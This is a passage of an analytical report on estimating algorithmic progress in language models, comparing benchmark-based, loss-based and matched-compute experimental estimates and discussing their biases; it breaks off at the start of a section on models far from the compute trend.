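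The appendix also estimates the reverse, how much more capable models become each year at a fixed amount of compute. For 19 reference levels between about 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Ho and colleagues gathered the models within a factor of √2 of the level and fitted a line through the successive capability records. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 1.6. Converting this rise into a compute factor requires the slope. With the average slope of 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units a year is equivalent to using about 11 times more compute each year. With the slopes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the factors are 7 and 28. The factor of 11 agrees with the median from the bands, as expected if the slope is about right, because both describe the same set of models.

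Another comparison at fixed compute uses two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, an openly released model from August 2025. According to Epoch AI, they took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU. Epoch converted the difference in scores into compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It found an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to about 30 to 3,000 times over five years.

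This estimate is lower than the others in this section, but the five years between the two models are a big advantage, because over that long a period an error in either model's compute hardly affects the yearly rate. The conversion is the weak point. It rests on a single benchmark and applies a slope from non-reasoning models to gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model.

### Two models a month apart

The least believable results come from models released close together. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. GPT-5 followed about a month later, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, the compute needed for that level of capability would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues give this as an example of what the method can produce when applied carelessly.

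The yearly rate is f^(12/m), where f is the factor by which compute fell and m is the number of months the fall took. The table gives this rate for a fivefold fall, and for the same fall if the compute estimate were off by a factor of two.

| Gap between releases | Yearly rate for a 5-fold fall | Yearly rate for a 2.5-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 244 million times | 60,000 times |
| 3 months | 625 times | 39 times |
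| 6 months | 25 times | 6 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

Compute figures for closed models are often off by a factor of two. An error that size barely affects the estimated yearly drop in compute if the two models compared are two years apart, but it changes the estimate 4,000-fold if they are one month apart.

The comparison would fail even with better data, because release dates don't show when anyone found the better methods. OpenAI and xAI were developing their models at the same time, and the fivefold difference reflects the two companies' different training methods and priorities. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's low compute to new post-training techniques that let OpenAI start from a smaller model.

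Scher's main analysis leaves out Grok 4 because its compute estimate is too uncertain. When he included every model with an estimate, the compute needed to score 50 points appeared to fall by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ per year, based on a trend line through three models spanning two months. Grok 3 caused a milder version of the same problem. It was the first model in his data to reach 45 points, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher points out that this gap doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement across the field in that week.

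Scher and Ho's team both take the median across many lines, which keeps these cases from determining the result. Requiring each line to cover at least a year or two would be safer still, but it would leave very few lines for the most capable models.

### Why catch-up is faster, and what each rate is for

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers have advantages over leaders. If better training recipes were the only factor, the two rates would be equal.

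Distillation is the main reason later developers can match an earlier score with less compute. The first developer to reach a score has also often used more compute than necessary, so part of the later reduction comes from removing waste. FLOP counts for distilled models usually understate the compute involved because they leave out the teacher model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the missing compute includes both training the teacher and using it to generate the student's training material. Epoch's estimates, which Scher used, leave out compute for generating synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, that was equal to about a quarter of the pretraining compute.

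Conversely, if new recipes help most in very large training runs, a follower using less compute gains less than the leader, and catch-up rates would understate frontier progress. The evidence so far weakly suggests that followers' advantages outweigh this effect. Scher's median of 16× per year and the appendix's 10× are both above the 6× that Ho and colleagues found for the most capable models, but the intervals overlap heavily.

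Catch-up rates are the right figures for questions about how AI capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At a catch-up rate of 3x a year, a competitor that can afford only a tenth of the compute of a leading training run would need about 25 months to reach the same capability. At 20x a year it would need about 9 months, and at 60x about 7. The difference between 20x and 60x therefore matters much less for policy than the difference between 3x and 20x, and Scher's data give the clearest evidence on the latter.

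Forecasts of how capable a model the leading developers could train with a fixed stock of chips have to be based on the frontier rate, because these developers have no stronger model to copy.

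## Estimates from language-modelling loss and why they disagree with benchmarks

Loss, the average error in predicting the next token, stays informative for much longer than a benchmark score does. Even a very weak model has a loss on any text, so researchers can compare a model from 2012 directly with one from 2023. The main estimate based on loss puts algorithmic progress at a factor of about 2.7 a year, less than half the factor of 6 that Ho and colleagues found from benchmark scores.

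### Loss on the same texts from 2012 to 2023

Ho had also led the loss-based study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with Tamay Besiroglu. Their team collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated another 25 models themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. About 231 models had the publication date, parameter count N, number of training tokens D, and perplexity that the analysis needed. The team used at most three models from any one paper, because near-copies would have made the result look more certain than it was.

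They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let the terms for N and D also shrink with time:

loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−g × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h measure how fast the two terms fall when N and D stay the same. The team left out the constant term E because they couldn't determine it from their data. They report that including it doesn't change the result in practice.

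To convert this progress into compute, the team asked how many years of it lower a term as much as doubling N or D. Suppose that doubling the training text cuts the data term by 7%, and that better methods cut it by 3.5% a year. Two years of progress then lower the term about as much as doubling the data. The doubling time is ln 2 × β/h for effective data and ln 2 × α/g for effective parameters. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of N and D add. If effective data doubled every year and effective parameters every two years, effective compute would double one and a half times a year, or once every eight months.

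The median estimate is one doubling every 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year (2^(12/8.4)). The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. But the team tried around 90 versions of the formula, and several predicted held-out models about as well as the one they chose. Pooling the ten best gives a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256 to 1.6 times a year.

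The study also found that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, lowered loss by about 4.6% compared with older designs of the same size. Reaching the same loss without the transformer would have taken about 7 times more compute (interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Compounding the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods alone multiplied effective compute by about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The team is rightly wary of the 22,000 figure, because no newer model in their data matched an older one with even 10,000 times less compute. One reason, which doesn't undermine the estimate, is that nobody in 2014 trained a model with an enormous amount of compute, so there was no older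 model to match by that margin. The other is that some new methods may do little for tiny models, in which case the gains from different years can't simply be multiplied together.

Most of the measured efficiency gain came from the data term. In the breakdown of progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, more efficient use of data accounts for 6.4%, more efficient use of parameters for 0.8%, and scale for the rest. The formula doesn't separate better learning methods from better text, so cleaner training data also counts as algorithmic progress.

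### Whitfill's criticism

The formula includes the date but not the developer, so using it means assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, the lead author of the time-horizon study, objected that this could bias the estimate a lot in either direction. Ho recounts the objection in his Epoch AI newsletter essay and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

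The direction of the bias depends on which laboratories train the large models. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, a fit without a developer term attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute. This overstates the value of each doubling of compute, so a year's improvement appears equivalent to fewer doublings and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If skilled laboratories tend to use less compute, the estimated rate is too high.

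In the bad case for Ho's paper, algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and annual growth would be about 1.1 times instead of 2.7 times. Algorithmic progress would then be nearly irrelevant compared with the growth of training runs.

Mertens and colleagues gave each developer its own term and still found a shared gain of 3.5 times a year in their full sample and 1.6 among major developers. These results don't confirm the loss-based figure, because they come from different models and years and use a benchmark instead of loss. But they make the 1.1 figure look like an extreme case.

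### OpenAI's internal loss series

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a much more recent set of losses. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) dates the post to 22 November 2026. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for their models based partly on this measure, and as a first step he published OpenAI's own figures, starting with GPT-3.5.

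The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, kept out of the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot, so every model predicts the same files. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for loss. The post gives values in its text for only three models and shows the others as points on a plot.

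The last two columns below are calculated from the loss, assuming natural logarithms. The final column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
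| Range where Pachocki expects the next new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

Microsoft measured its model on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said it was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable, which is rare for two laboratories.

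Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared the models in the plot one by one. He sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception in those years is GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, and loss drops a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only in small part to AI systems doing the research.

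Benchmark scores rose during the flat stretch in the loss-based estimates. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.2 about 154. At 9.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that 28-point gain is equivalent to about 1,100 times more training compute, or roughly 13 times more each year. The two measures also rank models differently. GPT-4.5's base model predicts code better than GPT-5.2's, but GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index, about 16 points lower than GPT-5.2.

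The OpenAI series can't show whether the company's pretraining methods improved from 2023 to late 2025, because it doesn't include how much compute each model took. If a later base model matched GPT-4's loss with a fifth of the compute, its recipe was five times as efficient, but the two models would have the same loss on the plot. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want models that were cheaper to train and run, so its algorithms could have improved a good deal while loss stayed flat. Estimating a rate of progress requires both loss and compute, and the 2024 study had both.

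### Tokenizers and other doubts about the series

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Llama 3's tokens are 24% longer in English than Llama 2's, so if two models predicted English equally well, the one using Llama 3's tokenizer would have a 24% higher loss.

Mowshowitz passes on the concern that OpenAI's plot may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k. OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* confirms that GPT-4o and o4-mini use it. If the switch made tokens in OpenAI's code 3% longer, a new model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.94 instead of 0.91, and a slightly better model would look no better than GPT-4. That could hide some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain a flat line after GPT-4o, at least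 up to GPT-5, since *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that all of OpenAI's models since GPT-4o use o200k.

Dividing the total error by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer makes losses comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suleyman suggests bits per byte, the total error in bits divided by the size of the text file in bytes. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* also corrects for tokenization, and after this correction Meta's Llama Scout does substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

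OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text is small. This matters less than it might seem for comparing models, since a strangely written file raises every model's loss, but it could distort the comparison if the text resembles the training data of only some models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out.

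AI systems may also have written some of the code in the snapshot. Models can probably predict text from similar models more easily, which would make the newer ones look better than they are. No one outside OpenAI can check this from its public figures.

### Post-training

The loss-based rate of 2.7 times a year and the benchmark-based rate of 6 differ by a factor of about 2.2. Their intervals overlap so much that the difference could be noise. But there are at least five reasons to expect a difference, and most of them would make the benchmark-based rate higher.

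Post-training is the biggest reason the estimates disagree with benchmarks. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improve a model's answers without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and the 2024 study explicitly excludes them. OpenAI's post makes the same point about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This greatly increases what a model can do without changing the base model's loss.

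According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. A loss series would therefore show one model where benchmarks show several generations.

An upper estimate of post-training's effect attributes to it the whole rise on the index from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period when loss barely moved. That rise converts to about 13 times a year using the average compute slope, or about 8 to 28 times a year using the slopes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Not all of it should be credited to post-training, because the base models may have improved at things other than predicting OpenAI's code. But a small part of it would be enough to account for a gap of 2.2, and no other cause on the list is obviously large enough to do so alone.

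### Training data chosen with benchmarks in mind

Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered, rewritten and synthetic data, much of it aimed at the subjects that benchmarks test. Ho cites Beren Millidge's argument that this shift accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge points partly to the effort put into data. For example, the data supplier Surge AI had more than a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025.

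*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models pretrained on different collections of text and finds that they score higher on a benchmark when its words are more common in their training text. It measures this overlap with word-level unigram cross-entropy, which is based only on word frequencies and is lower when the overlap is greater. Since this measure doesn't capture reasoning or factual content, a developer can probably raise scores just by training on text that looks more like the test.

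Loss measured on old Wikipedia articles will mostly miss gains that come from changing the mix of training data. If a developer swaps some encyclopedia text for worked mathematics problems, its model may get much better at mathematics while its loss on Wikipedia gets slightly worse. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of many kinds of text, built so that nobody has to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to others.

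Only part of the effect is a bias, because a model trained on more mathematics really is better at mathematics, and the compute saved is real for anyone who wants that skill. The bias comes from tuning to the tests that laboratories advertise. The only rough measurement of this tuning is the gap that Ho and colleagues found between advertised benchmarks and others, which was equivalent to a doubling of compute and may be due to chance. If the gap built up over two and a half years, it would add a factor of about 1.3 a year. The broader gain from better-aimed data could be several times that, but nobody has measured it separately. Ho guesses that tuning to benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

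### Small changes in loss and an unknown floor

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in score. By the 2024 study's figures, the transformer's 4.6% reduction in loss was equivalent to using about 7 times more compute, and a 1% reduction is equivalent to about 1.5 times more. On a benchmark where ten times more compute adds 0.8 to the score's log-odds, 7 times more compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 67%.

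This steepness alone doesn't make the yearly rates disagree, because both methods divide a gain by the gain that extra compute would have brought. A measure that barely moves with compute is therefore divided by a small number. The disagreement comes from the floor, the E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, whose value is unknown. OpenAI notes that as models approach the floor, smaller falls in loss will accompany larger gains in ability.

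One example is the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in OpenAI's series. We assume for illustration that ten times more compute removes 20% of the loss above the floor.

| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, before and after | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | about 900 times |

Not knowing the floor of the loss is as serious a problem as not knowing the ceiling of a benchmark. If a model's loss is already close to the real floor, assuming a floor of zero makes progress look too slow. The effect on the estimate of 2.7 times a year is probably small, since the team tested it and older models were far from the floor. When converting OpenAI's recent losses into compute, however, this error could easily outweigh all the others.

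The table is also relevant to Pachocki's claim that particular abilities appeared at particular losses. He says that GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, and that a model at 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts the account but points out that everything improves over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematics doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower loss. Post-training also changed between those two models.

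### Different years and different sizes of model

The 2024 study covers models from 2012 to 2023, many of them tiny, that span eight orders of magnitude of compute. The capability trend behind the estimate of 6 times a year starts in 2023 and covers the largest models of its time. The two studies could both be right if progress has sped up, or if new methods help large runs more than small ones.

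There is some evidence that progress has sped up. Ho and Besiroglu's team split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated rate was higher after the split every time. The difference was large only for the 2017 split, and the team says its data are too thin to detect modest changes. Later benchmark results give stronger hints. Epoch AI's index rose much faster after April 2024, though that is also when reasoning models arrived.

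The choice of years can greatly change the estimate. In the time-horizon calculation, switching to the faster recent trend raised the estimate of algorithmic progress about sevenfold, more than enough to cover the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. But much of the recent acceleration came from post-training, so the effects of post-training and the choice of years overlap and can't be multiplied together.

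The 2024 study provides little evidence on whether the transformer's gain depends on scale. Its formula gives nearly the same gain at 10²² FLOP (6.6 times) and 10²⁵ FLOP (7.2 times), but it assumes that the transformer lowers loss by the same proportion at every size, so the estimated gain could not have varied much.

### Old test text and modern training data

In the early years, researchers often trained and tested a model on parts of the same small collection. A modern model trains on a huge mixture of web pages, code and books, and is then tested on articles whose style and format make up a small share of that mixture. This mismatch raises its loss and makes progress look slower than it was. Each 1% reduction in loss takes about 1.5 times the compute, so a mismatch that raised loss by 5% would hide a factor of about 9 in compute. Over eleven years, that is a factor of 1.2 a year, which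 is noticeable but too small to explain the gap.

Two possible errors in the loss data would instead make the loss-based rate too high, so the true gap with benchmarks would be larger than it looks. Web collections include Wikipedia, so some newer models may have seen the test articles in training. Researchers may also have moved to more favourable ways of measuring perplexity over the years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* mentions this risk but considers the improvements too big for it to explain.

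OpenAI's series probably also has this second bias. Little of the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 was code, and Pachocki concedes that their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability. Developers have since trained models on far more code. Even among the models on the plot, part of the fall in loss may come from training data that better matches the test text, and an evaluation on ordinary prose could show slower progress.

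## Experiments that train old and new recipes at matched compute

In OpenAI's loss series, data, architecture and compute all changed from one model to the next, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Every dataset of released models has this problem. An experimenter can avoid it by training an old recipe and a new one on the same data with the same number of operations and comparing the results.

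*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an early example, although it held accuracy fixed and let compute vary. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model tested, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations.

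The measured efficiency gain is also sensitive to the training schedule. Smoothing the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step) often raised the measured efficiency of newer models two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

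### Small LSTMs and small transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a much fuller experiment on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to try to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the loss-based study had found between 2012 and 2023. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revision a year later changed several of the numbers.

Gundlach and colleagues trained an old recipe, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), and two kinds of transformer on the same sample of web text. LSTMs were a common design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once. The "modern" transformer has refinements that developers adopted after 2017. The "retro" one uses an older activation function, normalisation,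 position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The researchers tuned all three recipes equally. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11 million. According to Epoch AI, the runs took between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTMs staying below 10¹⁷.

The team compared recipes at a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of 200), which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Models this small barely predict text. In the revised results, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach that loss. The team didn't test mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets or better tokenizers, but including published estimates for them still leaves the total gain below 100-fold.

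They also swapped out one component of the modern transformer at a time. Multiplying the separate gains from the four refinements predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When the switch from the LSTM is included, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain is 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component lowers efficiency more in a modern model than it did alongside the parts it was designed for. Combining the gains from separate papers therefore probably exaggerates their total effect.

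The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened with compute. In the first version, it grew from a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. To estimate the gap for real models, the team fitted a line to each recipe's results on logarithmic axes and extended it.

| Efficiency gain over the LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer, 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
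| Transformer, training compute typical of 2017 | 91 times | 77 times |
| All innovations, training compute of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |
| Yearly average, 2012 to 2023 | 2.23 times | 2.1 times |

The first version also gave a gain of over 20,000 times at roughly 10²³ FLOP, which it took as the compute frontier of 2025. That frontier comes from Epoch AI's long-run trend for notable models, and the largest runs used far more compute. GPT-4 took about 1,600 times the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP assumed for 2023. The revised figures imply that the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If that holds up to GPT-4's scale, the gain there would be about nine times larger, or about 2.6 times a year over the same eleven years instead of 2.1.

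Most of the total comes from two innovations, the transformer and "Chinchilla rebalancing", which corrected how developers split compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into parameters. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change with a scaling formula rather than measuring it. The two splits do about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, and the newer one's advantage grows with compute. In the first version of their paper, the newer split was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels and nearly 10 times as efficient at 2025 levels.

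Together these two innovations improve efficiency by a factor of roughly 1,300, and all the others the team counted add a factor of about 2.6. Because efficiency gains multiply, the revised total is 3,360, and the two innovations account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

### Why scaling can look like a stream of new ideas

One innovation can produce years of measured progress. Suppose an old recipe gains 10 points of capability from every tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 13. The last column shows how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one.

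| Training compute (FLOP) | Old recipe | New recipe | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50 | 60 | 10 times |
| 10²¹ | 60 | 73 | 20 times |
| 10²² | 70 | 86 | 40 times |
| 10²³ | 80 | 99 | 79 times |

The new recipe is the same in every row. With each tenfold increase in compute its lead grows by 3 points, and the old recipe needs twice as much compute to make up 3 points. In general:

efficiency gain = constant × (training compute)^(new slope / old slope − 1)

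Here the exponent is 0.3. With parallel lines it would be zero and the gain would stay constant.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training compute grew 4.2 times a year. In the example, that growth alone would multiply the measured efficiency gain by about 1.5 each year, even with no new ideas after the first row. Their own extrapolation for transformers against LSTMs gives growth of 63% a year. The same series of models shows no growth against an ordinary dense transformer, because the only advantage they assume over that baseline is a constant factor of 2 from the mixture-of-experts design.

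This is a serious problem for any model that assumes parallel lines, such as the equation with a fixed slope k and an offset b. In the example, the new recipe gains 39 points between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. An analyst who takes k from the old recipe will attribute 30 of these points to compute and 9 to better methods, which is equivalent to 8 times more compute. An analyst who takes k from the new recipe will find no progress in methods. Both fits match the past data equally well, but the first analyst would wrongly expect the offset to keep rising if developers stopped scaling up.

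Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this to the first version's figures. With growing compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that would have come from replacing LSTMs with transformers. (The paper's own text gives an even lower gain of 20 times at that scale.)

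This problem affects some of the estimates in the earlier sections more than others. The loss-based study covers 2012 to 2023, so its estimate of 2.7 times a year includes the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs. The capability-score estimate of 6 times a year starts in 2023, when the leading models were already transformers, and the lines for retro and modern transformers were nearly parallel. If scale dependence explains the later gains, it would have to come from some other innovation.

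The gain from mixture-of-experts plausibly grows with compute, and Forethought cites two studies in which it does. Its size is far from settled. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, while Gundlach and colleagues assume it is at most twofold at any size.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), a University of Chicago team, drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* a few months before Gundlach and colleagues' first version. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps at high compute.

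They first estimated gains from published results. In the original transformer paper, the base model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train for translation, while the best rival on one language pair took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. From this and a similar comparison, they estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times. They estimated gains of about 1.7 times each for two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings. Their upper figure for mixture-of-experts, 11 times, is less useful because it attributes to that one change the whole difference in chip-hours between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also differ in data and much else.

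They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each change, they compared how many training steps the model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a model never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target.

| Change to the baseline | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
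| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 times | 1.42 times |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.87 times | 1.35 times |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 times | 1.80 times |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 times | 0.93 times |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 times | 0.96 times |

FlashAttention computes attention faster by making better use of a chip's memory. It barely changed the number of steps but cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, a saving that does not show up in a FLOP count. The last two rows are versions of attention that need less compute.

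The results only weakly support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances, though Sanderson and colleagues read them as supporting it. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent ones went from harmful to neutral, and neither beat the baseline according to the published gains. The models also trained for only 50,000 steps, while the full-size version needs about 600,000 to converge.

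The results for the larger model also seem to contain an error. Multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the team's definition, their gains should then be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at this size, which would fit the argument better than the published gain does.

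### Can small experiments find large-scale gains?

If the biggest gains appear only at scale, researchers with little compute may never discover them. Josephson (2025), one of the Chicago team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He concludes that an explosion of progress from software alone would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

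Tom Davidson disagrees. He co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which the Chicago team measures. He argues that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to detect many compute-dependent gains. This seems right, so the past record and Davidson's objection are weak evidence about researchers limited to much less compute.

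Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, Epoch AI reports. Data filtering may be one of them. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, capping the size of training runs would work better than people expect, because methods would improve more slowly below the cap. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, stress that compute-independent advances would continue under any limit on hardware. Both can be true, but it matters how much progress would continue, and the Chicago experiments measure only three compute-independent advances.

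### Extending the lines to frontier models

Extrapolation is the weakest step in Gundlach and colleagues' argument. The transformer runs stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so reaching 10²³ means extending the lines by five or six orders of magnitude. Small errors in slope matter a lot over that distance. If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the transformer's line is about 1.3 times as steep as the LSTM's. Making the LSTM's line just 5% steeper would cut the estimated gain at 10²² FLOP by a factor of 2.7, even if the gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP stayed the same.

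Their sensitivity analysis puts the gain at 2023 compute between 485 and 35,860 times. Over eleven years, that is about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. The yearly rate is therefore much better supported than the total, provided that the lines stay straight.

The lines may not hold when extrapolated. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on balancing model size and data, which Chinchilla corrected, partly to fitting scaling laws to models that were too small. But the Chicago team's figure of 20 to 50 times for the transformer comes from real models at roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77 times for 2017 is higher but of the same order, which is some evidence that the lines hold for at least the first part of the extrapolation.

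A comparison between recipes is also unfair if one of them is badly tuned. Many laboratories have worked for years on scaling transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published research on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings exist for larger LSTMs, the real gap is smaller than the extrapolated one.

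The experiments also didn't test changes in training data, which may affect the slope of the line as well as its height. Their transformer's loss above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of 0.094, close to what another group found with the same tokenizer and similar data. Hoffmann and colleagues, with different data and a different tokenizer, got 0.154. One large study of datasets claims a tenfold efficiency gain for its best collection of text, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. The revised total of 3,360 is about 6.5 times smaller than the loss-based 22,000, and better data could plausibly explain much of that gap.

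The experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but it knows of no conclusive evidence for this. Nobody has published a curve of efficiency gain against compute for reinforcement learning, like the one for transformers and LSTMs.

Scale dependence also can't explain much of the improvement in models in 2025. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that training compute didn't grow much that year, and a steeper line brings larger gains only when developers increase compute. He thinks better data more likely explains that year's gains, although better data could itself make the line steeper. His guess for overall progress, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The 2.1× a year from the pretraining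 experiments is at the bottom of that range.

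## Models that score far above or below the compute trend

When researchers plot capability scores against training compute, some models land far from the trend line. In the best-known pair, GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4.5 with less compute. Such comparisons are less controlled than an experiment that trains two recipes at equal compute, because released models also differ in the data, methods and hardware their developers had.

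### Reading a distance as a compute factor

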